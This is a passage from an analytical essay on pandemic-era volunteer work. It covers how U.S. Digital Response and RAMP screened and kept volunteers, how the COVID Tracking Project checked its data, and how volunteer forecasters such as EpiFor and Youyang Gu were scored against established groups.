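U.S. Digital Response (2020) reported that by the end of that year 6,000 people had offered to help, and that it had deployed more than 550 of them and worked on over 250 projects. When Seattle asked for help with two free COVID-19 testing sites, the organisation found volunteers within hours, and the sites opened within three weeks. Four volunteers helped get the Kansas unemployment benefits website working again. Others built a questionnaire that told small businesses which federal loans they could apply for, and more than 50,000 borrowers in New Jersey used it in its first week.

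These volunteers had an easier start than RAMP's because a sign-up page for a testing site is much like any other sign-up page. An experienced web developer mostly needs to learn the city's rules and constraints.

U.S. Digital Response screens volunteers fairly strictly. Its sign-up form, *Raising Your Hand*, asks for mid-level or senior experience and warns that a placement could take many months. Staff read the forms and call people who might suit an open role. They interview each volunteer on skill, dependability, humility and availability, according to the organization's *Modernizing government services that help communities thrive*. Humility is on the list because volunteers work for officials who may want something less exciting than the volunteers would have built. Volunteers take an oath to follow the host's direction and to ask how they can help before proposing new ways of doing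 things. They also sign an agreement to keep the host's data confidential, follow security rules and make no commitments on its behalf.

The organisation is still active, but most of its work is no longer emergency work. It provides software to election offices and has helped New Jersey use AI to translate information about unemployment benefits. Volunteers now start two to four weeks after a request, and a project usually lasts two to four months. The chief executive, Walha (2026), reports nearly 700 projects in her letter *It's annual report season, and we skipped the victory lap this year*. She also says that a model built for speed is not enough for lasting change, because many governments can launch a service but not sustain it. She reports that 81% of partners would recommend the organisation to their peers, which is easier to believe than the 100% given on its website.

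Walha puts the volunteers' work since 2020 at the equivalent of 121 full-time employees, by which she probably means 121 person-years in total. That would be about 140 hours for each of the 1,500 or more volunteers deployed by early 2025, which is reasonable for people who typically work ten hours a week for two or three months and sometimes come back for another project. It would be 1.8 days for each of the nearly 15,000 people now registered with the organisation, close to RAMP's 1.6.

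### When a volunteer is a net gain

A simple sum shows why both organisations used so few of the people who offered. Suppose a host institution is deciding whether to take on one more volunteer. Let *U* be the useful hours she will work if she stays, after subtracting the time she spends learning. Let *p* be the chance that she stays, and *E* the hours that the host's experts will spend choosing her, explaining the work and checking what she does. An expert's hour is usually worth more than a newcomer's, so let *k* be the number of volunteer hours that the host would accept in exchange for one expert hour. Then:

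**net gain = (p × U) − (k × E)**

The calculation assumes that a volunteer who leaves early produces nothing useful and takes as much expert time as one who stays. That is a little too pessimistic, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. In both examples below, *k* is 3.

For example, a web developer might join a city's benefits project for ten hours a week over ten weeks. She spends 20 of her 100 hours learning, so *U* is 80, and *p* is 0.8. The city gives one hour of an official's time a week, which is what U.S. Digital Response asks for, so *E* is 10. The expected useful work is 64 hours and the official's time counts as 30 volunteer hours, so the city gains the equivalent of 34 volunteer hours.

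Suppose a physicist offers an epidemic modelling team five hours a week for eight weeks. He needs 20 of his 40 hours to learn the model, so *U* is 20, and because he also has a demanding job, he has only an even chance of staying. His expected useful work is therefore 10 hours. An expert on the team spends 12 hours explaining the code and checking his changes, which is equivalent to 36 of his hours, so the team loses 26 hours overall. It would still lose 2 hours if an expert's hour were worth no more than his.

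The numbers are invented, apart from the time commitments in the first example, but they help explain RAMP's choices. If the same physicist could work 35 hours a week, *U* would rise to 260 and the team would gain 94 hours. The learning and explaining take the same time however long he then works, which is a good reason to prefer people who can give most of their week. Teaching many people at once also helps. If 20 part-time physicists shared the 12 hours of explanation, and the team had no further checking to do, the team's loss from explaining would fall from 36 hours per person to 1.8, and each physicist would bring a small gain of about 8 hours. Recorded lectures reduce the loss further.

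Because *k* is highest in the first weeks of a crisis, a volunteer who would clearly help over four months can still be a net loss in those weeks. A host may reasonably turn away someone it would welcome two months later.

The sum also gives a rough test of RAMP's secondments. Ackland and colleagues count the time that volunteers gave to SPI-M's groups but not the time that SPI-M's modellers spent on the volunteers. At 35 days per response and a *k* of 3, the secondments were a net gain unless each one took more than about 12 days of a modeller's time. That seems unlikely, because the volunteers were chosen for already having the skill a team had asked for, so RAMP probably left SPI-M better off.

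### How many volunteers stay

Both organisations lost most of their volunteers before the volunteers had done any work. The later figures for U.S. Digital Response come from its *Five years of impact* (2025).

| Programme | Offered to help | Matched or deployed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP, by August 2020 | 2,028 survey responses | 211 responses offered to teams | 10% |
| U.S. Digital Response, end of 2020 | 6,000 people | 550+ people | 9% |
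| U.S. Digital Response, early 2025 | 10,000+ people | 1,500+ people | about 15% |

These people had been given nothing to do, and volunteers become less available as they wait. Some of RAMP's volunteers were on furlough, which was temporary. The Royal Society sensibly planned to check that people were still on its mailing list before approaching them, because someone who offered to help in March may no longer be able or willing to in June.

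U.S. Digital Response's *Put your expertise to work for the public good* has the clearest figures on people who did start work. It reports that 96% of volunteers say they would like to volunteer again and that 40% go on to do more than one project, so surveys of enthusiasm are an unreliable guide to how many will return. The 40% depends partly on whether volunteers can find another project that suits them, as well as on their loyalty. It also leaves out anyone who quit halfway through a first project, which is the kind of drop-off that hurts a host most.

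Volunteer losses are easier to see in projects that need people every day. At the COVID Tracking Project, active volunteers made up well under half of everyone who ever took part. The IT Army of Ukraine also shrank as the war went on.

To reduce drop-off, U.S. Digital Response asks about availability before it places anyone, so people who can't spare ten hours a week tend to drop out before a host has put any work into them. It also gives each project a written scope and an expected end date, and each volunteer a staff adviser and regular check-ins. The 40% figure can't show which of these measures works, because the organisation uses them all together. The early check on availability probably achieves the most for the effort, since it takes only a short phone call and raises *p* before any expert has spent time on the volunteer.

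Credit may matter more to academics. Participants in the 2023 workshop complained that confidential reports and software had done little for their careers, and that senior or well-connected people got most of the recognition. RAMP's organisers kept track of the reports that volunteers had co-written and planned to publish some of them in a special journal issue. The workshop's participants also described burnout from overwork at every level of seniority. A burnt-out volunteer can leave, and if she is the only person who understands a piece of code, the host loses the use of that code too.

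Looking after volunteers takes a lot of work. According to U.S. Digital Response's *A Year in Review* (2023), the organisation began with no paid staff but had nearly 30 full-time employees by the start of 2023. If Walha's 121 does mean person-years, U.S. Digital Response's volunteers have supplied an average of about 20 person-years of work a year. The organisation probably had more paid labour than volunteer labour in 2023, although its employees run projects as well as managing volunteers.

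## Checking data collected by volunteers

Even a volunteer who stays for months can still type the wrong number. Volunteers at the COVID Tracking Project entered almost 800 numbers every afternoon, and newspapers, epidemiologists and the White House relied on the data. Having a second person check each number works very well against typing mistakes, but it helps much less when a state web page misleads everyone who reads it. The worst known problems in the project's data came from misleading pages.

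### Two spreadsheets

On 4 March 2020 Robinson Meyer phoned Alexis Madrigal, a fellow writer at The Atlantic, because nobody could say how many Americans had taken a coronavirus test. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had just stopped publishing a national total. The agency said most testing was now happening in the states, according to 99% Invisible's *Pandemic Tracking and the Future of Data*. Meyer and Madrigal divided the states between them, searched health department websites overnight and wrote to all fifty. They could confirm tests on only 1,895 people, Columbia Journalism Review reports, while federal officials were talking about millions of tests.

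Their article came out on 6 March. Jeff Hammerbacher, a data scientist who had known Madrigal at university, emailed to ask whether they had used his spreadsheet, which they had never seen. It had several days of counts in a consistent layout, with notes on each state's quirks, while theirs was a snapshot full of quotations from officials, so his became the framework for a joint effort. They joined up on 7 March and called for volunteers, according to Tableau (2020). Erin Kissane, an editor, was the first to answer and became the managing editor. They all expected the CDC to make the work unnecessary within a week or two, but they published every day for a year.

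The project covered the 50 states, five territories and the District of Columbia, which it called 56 states for short. Its volunteers took whichever states were next in the queue, so Wyoming got the same attention as New York. Working from a fixed list helped prevent the gaps in coverage that are common with open calls. When another group asked volunteers across the country later that March to report their county's pandemic measures, the responses left large gaps where few people live, as *Crowdsourcing County-Level Data on Early COVID-19 Policy Interventions in the United States* (2021) describes. The researchers then tried paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

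### One afternoon's shift

*Amanda's COVID Tracking Project Shift* describes how Amanda worked on Monday 26 October 2020. The day's lead checker messaged her on Slack, and she started at 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. She entered data for South Dakota, Idaho, Connecticut and Washington. For each state, she read the notes attached to the spreadsheet's cells, found the figures on the state's website and typed them in. Once she misread a note and began to enter the wrong figure, but the cell turned red and she fixed it before marking the row as done. She left several columns blank because the states hadn't published those numbers.

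Another volunteer that month, Serafina (2020), wrote in *Serafina's COVID Tracking Reflection* that she was glad the project put quality ahead of speed. She said its detailed instructions helped newcomers find data on complicated and sometimes hidden pages.

At the Covid Tracking Project, one volunteer, the "checker", entered a state's numbers and a second, the "double-checker", went over them. If the two couldn't settle what a number meant, more experienced staff decided. BloombergQuint's *Data Heroes of Covid Tracking Project Are Still Filling U.S. Government Void* describes a shift in which its reporter spotted an error in the Kansas numbers, then swapped two digits in Maine's, a mistake someone else quickly caught. Volunteers had 800 numbers to enter for 56 jurisdictions, or about 14 each. The whole job took about three hours, and the project published the results between 5:30 and 7 p.m.

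The volunteers also saved screenshots of the state pages. A state could change its website overnight, and without a screenshot nobody could have told a volunteer's mistake from a state's revision. The volunteers wrote public notes about changes and anomalies, and in December 2020 the project published a list of the sources for every data point. UCSF, which holds the archive, has since built a tool that shows a number alongside its original source, any later corrections and the Slack discussion about it.

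### Why copying the numbers took people

Many other trackers used scrapers, programs that automatically copy numbers from web pages. The COVID Tracking Project had some too, but states published their data in too many ways, and changed them too often, for scrapers to collect everything. According to the project's FAQ, volunteers often took numbers from PDFs and livestreamed press conferences. Hawaii's lieutenant governor usually posted hospital figures first on Twitter or Instagram. On one shift, volunteers waited for him to finish an online chat with Anthony Fauci and eventually found the numbers in an Instagram story, a post that disappears after a day.

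Sometimes a program was the only practical way to get a number. Missouri's dashboard did not show the total number of specimens tested, so the project retrieved it from the underlying data with a machine query. The project asked volunteer programmers to learn manual collection before they worked on its tools. In *Data infrastructure at the COVID Tracking Project*, Kodysh, who built some of those tools, lists not automating too quickly among the lessons.

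The hardest part was knowing what each state was counting. A state could report its total tests in any of three units, and some didn't say which. Suppose someone gives two swabs at a testing site once a week for four weeks. The table shows how much that person would add to the total in each unit, and names a state that the COVID Tracking Project charted in that unit.

| Unit | What it counts | This person adds | Example |
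|---|---|---|---|
| Specimens | Swabs that a laboratory processes | 8 | Georgia |
| Test encounters | People who take a test on a given day, added up over the days | 4 | Hawaii |
| People | Individuals who have ever taken a test | 1 | Idaho |

The choice of unit makes a large difference. On its last day of collection, the COVID Tracking Project recorded 806,351 people tested in Rhode Island and 3,123,348 test encounters, nearly four times as many. In Wyoming, it recorded 38,993 positive specimens. Dividing by the 649,293 specimens tested gives a positivity rate of 6%, but dividing by the 228,661 people tested gives 17%. Governments used positivity rates to decide on travel rules and reopening, and somebody comparing two states could easily have mistaken a difference in units for a difference in infection.

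Hammerbacher had run into this problem in the first days. Laboratories normally tested two specimens per person, so he halved the specimen counts to estimate people. For months afterwards the project usually added a state's positive and negative results, which mostly gave a count of people, but it used whatever figures were available. On 17 September 2020 it changed the national total to use specimens or encounters for four states that had previously counted people. That added 2,136,206 tests to the national total, spread back over the months since March. The increase came from the change in units and didn't imply that volunteers had made typing errors.

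### How much checking helps

The benefit of redundancy is easy to put into numbers. Suppose 4% of first entries are wrong, and each of two checkers catches 80% of the errors in front of them. Each checker misses 20%, so the share of entries that stay wrong is:

**0.04 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%**

On a day with 800 entries, that means 32 errors before checking, about six after one checker and about one after two. A third checker would reduce that to one error every four days, but would probably be more useful entering data.

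Another method is to have three people do the task separately and accept the majority answer. If each is right 90% of the time and there are only two possible answers, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

**0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972**

If three people answer the same question independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to 2.8%. With five people, it falls below 1%. The method works even better for typed numbers, because people working independently seldom type the same wrong number. If all three answers differ, there is no majority, but the lead knows to check that entry.

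Both sums assume that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. But a double-checker who sees a plausible number already entered may not check it carefully. If the second checker catches only 40% of what the first one missed, 0.48% of entries stay wrong, three times as many as before. Entering the number a second time without seeing the first answer avoids this problem but takes longer. The sums also assume that mistakes are honest, since someone making false entries deliberately would choose ones that checkers are likely to miss.

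A misleading source does more damage. Suppose 3% of entries are wrong because of ordinary slips and another 1% because they come from pages that everybody misreads. Two checkers reduce the slips to 0.12%, but they misread the same pages and leave the other 1% untouched. The final error rate is 1.12%, seven times the rate in the first calculation, and adding more checkers couldn't get it below 1%.

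Voting has the same weakness. If each person is still right 90% of the time overall, but a misleading source makes everyone wrong on 5% of the questions, each person must be right about 94.7% of the time on the rest. A majority of three then gets 94.2% of all the answers right instead of 97.2%, and adding more voters can't raise that above 95%. Everyone will also agree on the wrong answers to the misleading questions, so a unanimous answer can still be wrong. Sorting tasks can have the same problem as data entry, and volunteers in Haiti miscategorised messages too.

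### Errors that checkers could not catch

Early in the pandemic, almost all the laboratory results reaching the CDC were from tests for the live virus. Then antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection, became common, and their results got mixed in. Daniel Pollock of the CDC told reporters that the agency could have acted sooner to fix this, according to KSL's *CDC, states’ reporting of virus test data causes confusion*. Some states also combined the two. Checking a volunteer's copy of such a total against the original would not have revealed that the total was wrong for its purpose.

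Adding up correct numbers could also give a misleading result. Only about two-thirds of the states reported how many COVID-19 patients had ever been in hospital, and fewer reported how many had ever been in intensive care. More states reported how many were currently in intensive care, so the project's national total of current intensive care patients was sometimes higher than its total of people who had ever been in intensive care, which is impossible. The project stopped displaying the cumulative totals on 16 November 2020. It also stopped publishing a national count of recoveries, because states defined recovery differently and several large ones didn't report it at all.

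In August 2020, Washington state stopped reporting its daily tests while it repaired its reporting system. COVID Exit Strategy (2020), a site that used the project's data, divided cases by total tests and showed a positivity rate of 100%. The volunteers were right to leave the cell blank, but the site's program still treated the missing tests as if nobody had tested negative.

The project's best answer to these problems was to research definitions separately from the daily numbers. One reviewer read a state's documentation and chose a label for what it counted, a second checked the label, and a third went through the research again and summarised it. According to the COVID Tracking Project's notes on the process, reviewers marked a definition as unclear if a state called its tests "molecular" or "viral" without explaining the term. That was sensible, because if all three reviewers had made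 the same guess, their agreement would have looked like confirmation. The volunteers also phoned states to ask what they meant, which adds information that another reader of the same page usually can't.

### Comparing the figures with the CDC's

In May 2020 the CDC began publishing test counts for every state. Defense One's *The State and Federal Data on COVID-19 Testing Don’t Match Up* (2020), written by members of the project, compared the CDC's figures with the states' own. The national totals for tests, cases and deaths matched well, but the test counts differed by more than 10% in 22 states, and by more than 25% in 13 of those.

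The national test totals matched partly by luck, because large discrepancies in two states almost cancelled out. Florida had reported about 700,000 tests, but the CDC's figure for the state was more than 919,000, about 219,000 more. California had reported 1,133,906, but the CDC's figure was 924,696, about 209,000 fewer. Anyone who had compared only the national totals would have concluded that both datasets were fine.

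Some of the gaps arose because one dataset counted people and the other counted tests, but the article argues that this couldn't explain all of them. Caitlin Rivers, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins University, suggested that the CDC might be including antibody tests in some states and missing delayed paperwork in others. The CDC also received results directly from hospitals and laboratories. The dates had to be aligned too, so the COVID Tracking Project's *cdc-comparison* matched CDC test data for 13 May with the project's figures published on 14 May, which covered the previous day.

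The comparison mostly tested the states' reporting against the federal government's, and it didn't measure how accurately the volunteers copied numbers. The close match on deaths isn't strong evidence that the counts were right, because the CDC was compiling its own quick count from state dashboards, as two members of the project's data team write in The Atlantic's *America’s Entire Understanding of the Pandemic Was Shaped by Messy Data* (2021). Two groups reading the same dashboard should agree even if it is wrong. OpenNews' *Comparison of four major COVID-19 data sources* found that the leading trackers generally drew on the same government agencies, so agreement among them has the same limitation, though it does make large copying errors unlikely.

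Hospital figures allowed a better test. From July 2020, hospitals had to report directly to the federal health department, while the project still took its numbers from the states. After a bad start, the federal count of current patients closely matched the project's, and in December the project began showing the two side by side. Both counts originally came from hospitals, and the federal data included some state reports. But the counts were mostly collected through different channels, so their agreement is the best evidence that the volunteers' figures were sound.

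### Grading the states

The project couldn't compel a state to publish anything, but it sent health departments a document explaining what they should report and graded them publicly. The first grades covered only basic data. A stricter system, announced on 23 April 2020, had 16 factors, including whether a state reported negative tests, patients in intensive care, and cases and deaths by race. According to BloombergQuint, only ten states had an A or A+ when grading began, but by November 40 states and territories did.

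It is hard to say how much of this the grades caused. Journalists and residents were also pressing states for better data, and many states would have improved their reporting anyway as their systems caught up. Kissane told Columbia Journalism Review in the project's first weeks that states had started reporting more clearly after volunteers asked them to, so requests alone had some effect before the stricter grades existed.

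The grades also measured completeness rather than accuracy, which was easy to miss. A state could raise its grade by filling in another column of data, even if its counts were poor. Florida received an A even though the Miami Herald found that its records were incomplete and that the state changed them without explanation. The John Locke Foundation's *Interpret North Carolina’s Historic COVID Data with Caution* (2021) pointed out that the state's health department advertised on its website that the project had rated its "data quality" A+. The project eventually replaced the letter grades with descriptions of how serious the problems were in different parts of each state's reporting.

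### The people who relied on it

The project's founders noticed that the numbers Vice President Mike Pence read out at press conferences were very close to their own. At first they thought their count matched a better federal one, but then they began to suspect that Pence was reading out their numbers, rounded. If so, the match did not independently confirm their count. Footnotes in a White House report on testing strategy from late April 2020 showed that the White House was using the project's data.

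More than 1,000 academic papers and 7,700 news stories had cited the COVID Tracking Project by the time it ended, according to the project. Its users included two presidential administrations, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration. Members of Congress used its data in at least 11 letters demanding answers about the pandemic response. This use shows how much people needed the data, but it isn't evidence that the data was accurate.

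Having so many users made the project harder to change. Some had connected their software to the public spreadsheet, which the project had never intended, and it broke whenever volunteers rearranged the sheet. Helping these users took so much time that the project announced it would take the sheet offline in December 2020 and direct everyone to its proper data feed.

A purely volunteer group would have struggled to do all this. By November 2020 The Atlantic had handled $1.42 million in donations for the project, and some of the project's 30 or so paid staff had begun as volunteers. Amanda French, who has a doctorate in English, signed up on 18 March while between jobs and became a paid team leader. Kara Schechtman, another early volunteer, became co-lead for data quality. Paying people like them kept their knowledge of each state's oddities in the project, and checkers need that knowledge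 to notice when a correctly copied number makes no sense.

Madrigal estimated in Columbia Journalism Review's *The COVID Tracking Project is nearly gone. Can we see clearly now?* that the work still took tens of thousands of hours. Even 20,000 hours would average 25 for each of the 800 or more volunteers and staff who took part, and the regulars must have done far more. Kissane said that some lost relatives to the disease while counting its victims.

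The project collected its last daily figures on 7 March 2021, exactly a year after it began. The founders had never thought volunteers should supply a country's main public health data, and they now believed that federal agencies were publishing much of that data adequately. Johns Hopkins took over the testing data, according to Campus Technology's *Johns Hopkins Now Compiling U.S. COVID Testing Data* (2021). A small team stayed for a couple of months to document what each state's numbers meant. Stopping was reasonable, but the handover was incomplete. Federal testing data for many states still had problems that spring, and more than a year into President Biden's term, the national pandemic dashboard he had promised did not exist.

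### Rescuing federal data in 2025

Volunteers have also worked to preserve government data. In late January 2025, US agencies began taking down web pages and datasets after President Trump's executive orders on gender and diversity. Librarians, researchers and other volunteers rushed to copy what was still online. The Data Rescue Project, which data librarians helped to organise, kept a public list of datasets already saved so that volunteers wouldn't copy the same ones. In February, Harvard Law School's Library Innovation Lab, whose staff had been collecting data since the previous year, released copies of more than 311,000 datasets listed on Data.gov, the federal data catalogue.

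Checking a copy is much easier than checking a COVID-19 count, because a computer can do nearly all of it. A program uses the contents of a file to calculate a short string of characters called a *checksum*. Changing even one digit in the file almost certainly changes the checksum. The Harvard lab packaged its files in a format that libraries use for such checks, with a list of every file and its checksum. Anyone who downloads the package can recalculate the checksums and find a missing or altered file in minutes. The lab also added digital signatures and timestamps, so that nobody could change a file and update the list to match without being detected.

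Completeness was harder to prove, because an archive could have a file for every entry in the government's catalogue and still lack some of the data. Some Data.gov entries link to a web page about a dataset, and the data is a click or two further on. The lab's program saved only what the catalogue linked to directly, so somebody had to open those pages and collect the rest separately.

A checksum also can't show whether an agency altered a file before anyone copied it. To check that, volunteers need an earlier copy, or at least two copies that different people made at different times. A matching checksum doesn't show that the numbers were right to begin with, either. A table of state test totals would still match its checksum if it added the number of people tested in Idaho to the number of specimens tested in Georgia.

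## Volunteer models and forecasts

A second volunteer can check a copied test count against the state's web page in seconds, but a forecast of next month's deaths can't be compared with the real count until weeks later. The forecast comes from a program that combines data with assumptions, such as how many people each infected person infects, and the output doesn't show whether an assumption is wrong.

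A small change in an assumption can greatly change a forecast. Imperial College London's Report 9, which helped push the British government towards lockdown in March 2020, tried several values of *R0*, including 2.4 and 2.6. R0 is the number of people an average case infects when nobody is immune. If each round of infection takes about five days, a month has six rounds. Starting from one case, the sixth round brings about 191 new infections (2.4⁶) at the lower value and 309 (2.6⁶) at the higher one. If R0 is really 3, it brings 729. The program runs equally well with any of these values, so nobody can tell which is right by reading the code.

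Some results can't be tested even afterwards. Imperial's figure of about half a million British deaths was for an epidemic that nobody tried to slow, but the government did try. The figure was a *scenario*, a result of the form "if we do this, that will happen". Officials need scenarios to choose a policy, but only a *forecast*, which predicts what will actually happen, can be scored properly.

### EpidemicForecasting

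Volunteers built EpidemicForecasting, or EpiFor, to give governments usable scenarios. Most of what is known about it comes from *What we tried*, an account by its founder, Jan Kulveit. Kulveit took a year away from AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, to work on COVID-19.

He expected academic modellers to focus on prestigious clients such as the American and British governments, leaving most of the world short of forecasts. He also expected them to base their models on confirmed cases instead of estimates of true infections, and to publish results that officials couldn't easily compare. He spent about two weeks trying to persuade better-placed people to act, then recruited colleagues from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and friends from the Czech effective altruism community.

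EpiFor began with skilled forecasters who had good records of predicting many kinds of events. They estimated things nobody could yet measure, such as how many people in a few countries actually had the virus. Simple mathematical models extended these estimates to other countries, and the results went into a large epidemic model. On EpiFor's website, users could choose a strong response, a mild one or none, and see the model's projection for it.

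The website spread widely in some countries, though not in the English-speaking ones, and EpiFor soon had more requests for help than it could handle. It gave priority to the largest clients, advising several state-level governments in Pakistan and joining a modelling consortium run by Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency. Advising each additional government took hours of an expert's time, unlike serving more visitors to the website, so EpiFor still had to drop the health ministry of a country with more than 100 million people.

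EpiFor released its database of government policies at almost the same time as Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, five minutes' walk away, released a similar one. The Blavatnik School had 100 volunteers and a better website, so EpiFor dropped its own database. Kulveit now doubts that this was right, because the Oxford data turned out to be extremely hard to use for estimating which policies worked. A trial analysis with the Oxford data would have been a better test than comparing staff and presentation.

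EpiFor had begun making its own estimates of policy effects in mid-March 2020. Imperial published an influential set on 30 March, but its dataset was too small to separate the effects of individual policies. If every country closes its schools and shops in the same week, researchers cannot use statistics to tell which closure helped. EpiFor rebuilt its model as a modified version of Imperial's and tested how much the results changed under different assumptions. The journal *Science* accepted the paper half a year after the work started.

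The published paper left out a cost-benefit analysis that governments needed. An early version included an online survey of how much people minded each restriction, for example two weeks of closed bars compared with two months of compulsory masks. A government could have used the results to weigh each policy's benefit against its burden on the public. The group removed the analysis after journal reviewers found the survey too easy to attack. Reviewers also objected to numbers based on forecasters' judgement, a central part of EpiFor's method.

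By June 2020 the group wanted to build a website that would warn Western countries of new waves about three months ahead. A large funder agreed to pay. But Oxford could not accept the money in a way that let the group hire forecasters in time, and the funder could not give it to a charity it had not vetted. Vetting would have taken too long and cost too much for a grant of about $100,000. No effective altruism funder offered the money instead, so the project ended. The experience later contributed to Kulveit's proposal for a standing reserve team.

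The quality of EpiFor's work is hard to judge. Kulveit says its website at one point had the world's best estimates of true infections, but no outsider seems to have scored them. Peer review at *Science* covered only the policy research. EpiFor also advised a vaccine manufacturer on choosing trial sites where the virus would be common months later. Kulveit estimates that this advice made little difference, because the virus turned out to be common in so many places.

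Kulveit also advised the Czech government, mostly separately from EpiFor. A reader pointed out that Czechia had recorded 3,694 deaths per million people, compared with 2,414 in the United Kingdom. Kulveit replied that the country had changed its health minister four times, that some ministers had little interest in outside advice, and that Czechia counted deaths better than its neighbours. These explanations may be true, but they mean that a country's death toll can't be used to judge its advisers.

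### How to score a forecast

American forecasters faced a much clearer test. In early April 2020 the CDC and Nicholas Reich's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of deaths in a common format every week. Universities, companies and individuals took part, and the listed contributors include people from two secondary schools. They needed almost no onboarding because none of them had to learn anyone else's model.

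Each forecast had a median and several intervals, such as a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, graded the forecasts with the *weighted interval score* (WIS). Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to apply it to epidemics. With *K* intervals, it is:

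**WIS = [½ × |y − m| + sum over intervals of (½ × α × width + miss)] ÷ (K + ½)**

Here *y* is the actual number of deaths and *m* is the forecast's median. For each interval, α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside it, so α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The *miss* is how far outside the interval the actual number fell, or zero if it fell inside. A lower score is better.

Suppose Ann and Ben both forecast 1,000 deaths, Ann with a 95% interval of 900 to 1,100 and Ben with one of 700 to 1,300. If 1,050 people die, both intervals contain the answer, and Ann gets the better score, 20 to Ben's 27, because her interval is narrower. If 1,150 people die, Ann's interval misses by 50 and she scores 87, which is worse than Ben's 60. Forecasters therefore do best by stating their actual uncertainty.

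Scores also have to be compared with a baseline, because deaths are easier to predict in a quiet month. The Hub's baseline predicted that next week's deaths would equal last week's, with a range based on how much the number had usually changed from week to week. Cramer and colleagues divided each model's error by the baseline's, after adjusting for how hard the model's weeks and places were to forecast. A relative score of 0.8 means 20% less error than the baseline, and a score above 1 means the model did worse than assuming no change.

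### Newcomers against established groups

Cramer and colleagues scored 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The table shows scores across the 50 states for the combined forecast, the baseline, four independent modellers and some of the established groups.

| Forecast | Who made it | Relative WIS | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | All eligible models combined | 0.61 | 90% |
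| UMass-MechBayes | University of Massachusetts | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen | A physicist in Canada | 0.64 | 86% |
| McConnell | A member of a software firm | 0.74 | 80% |
| Pagano | An individual with no affiliation | 0.77 | 72% |
| IHME | A health statistics institute in Seattle | 0.79 | 59% |
| CU-select | Columbia University | 0.92 | 72% |
| JHU_IDD | Johns Hopkins University | 0.99 | 82% |
| Baseline | "Same as last week" | 1.00 | 88% |
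| Walraven | An individual with no affiliation | 1.13 | 51% |
| epiforecasts | London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (no relation to EpiFor) | 3.17 | 87% |

The median score was 0.85 among the 25 models other than the ensemble and the two simplest. Three of the four independent modellers did better than the median, and Karlen came second. The epidemiologists in London came last. Their intervals contained the outcome almost as often as the baseline's did, so a few wildly wrong forecasts probably account for much of their bad average.

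These scores are good evidence that newcomers could forecast deaths a few weeks ahead, but they somewhat overstate newcomers' skill. The table includes only models that covered most places and weeks, so it leaves out anyone who gave up after a month. Deaths also follow infections by several weeks, which makes them easier to predict than cases. None of the scores shows that a newcomer could tell a government what would happen if it closed schools.

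The most famous newcomer, Youyang Gu, isn't in the table because he stopped forecasting deaths in October 2020. Gu was a data scientist in his twenties with two degrees from MIT. The television station ABC7 reports that he had worked in finance and built the first version of his website in two days at his parents' home in California. Gu (2020) says in the website's appeal for donations, *Help support an unbiased, rigorous, data-driven approach to COVID-19*, that he ran it alone and put in thousands of unpaid hours. More than 600 donors eventually gave $50,000.

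Gu's model simulated people moving from susceptible to exposed, infectious and then recovered or dead. A machine-learning program tried different values for the unknowns, such as how fast the virus spread in each state, and kept those that best reproduced the deaths already reported. It then ran the simulation forward. The model used no data on cases, testing or travel, which he thought could add more noise than information. He could update every forecast on a laptop in under half an hour.

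Gu started his model because two well-known forecasts disagreed widely. Imperial had warned of up to 2 million American deaths, while IHME expected about 60,000 by August, according to NDTV (2021). About 160,000 Americans had died by the start of August. Imperial's figure assumed no countermeasures, so comparing it with the actual toll is unfair, but IHME was predicting the actual toll and its forecast was about 100,000 too low.

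Gu scored his own model and its rivals every week. *Historical Performance* (2020), published on his site, reports that the three best state-by-state forecasts almost always came from the same five models: his own, those of UCLA, Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Massachusetts, and the Hub's ensemble. It also reports that a simple baseline beat many models over short periods. Because Gu was scoring his own model, his results need an outside check, especially as, according to his site, it had miscalculated some results for three rival models before September. Reich, who ran the Hub, made such a check. The Italian newspaper il manifesto global reports that he compared the forecasts with the actual data and found Gu's the best.

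Gu's early record was excellent, but it ended before the deadly winter of 2020–21. UCLA's model, which also regularly ranked in Gu's top five, scored 1.37, much worse than the baseline, over the longer period that Cramer and colleagues studied. Its 95% intervals contained only 31% of outcomes. Gu might have kept his lead through the winter, but six good months aren't enough to show that he would have.

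### What combining forecasts can and can't fix

The ensemble gave the best forecast for a particular state and week less often than any other model. But it was the only model to rank in the top half more than three-quarters of the time, and the only one to beat the baseline in every location. Officials can't know in advance which model will be best in a given week, so they should use the ensemble.

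Combining forecasts works because some of their errors cancel. Suppose four models predict 800, 950, 1,100 and 1,250 deaths, and 1,000 people die. The models are wrong by 150 on average, but the combined forecast, their average of 1,025, is wrong by only 25. If deaths suddenly rise to 1,500, all four models are too low, by 475 on average, and the combined forecast is also too low by 475. The volunteers who double-checked test counts had a similar problem when everyone misread the same page.

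The Hub's models tended to miss in the same direction, predicting too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. The ensemble did the same. Its four-week forecasts were at their worst in early December 2020, when 15 of the other 26 models beat it. The winter wave was growing then, and hospitals most needed reliable forecasts. In some waves, such as North Dakota's, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes.

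The forecasts also became less accurate further ahead. Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. Only two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their errors at that range were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week, mostly because they had underestimated how much deaths might rise. These errors cast doubt on EpiFor's hope of giving three months' warning of new waves. EpiFor planned to have forecasters predict when governments would impose restrictions. That might have helped, but nobody in the Hub was good at predicting new waves that far ahead.

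### Programmers and the Imperial code

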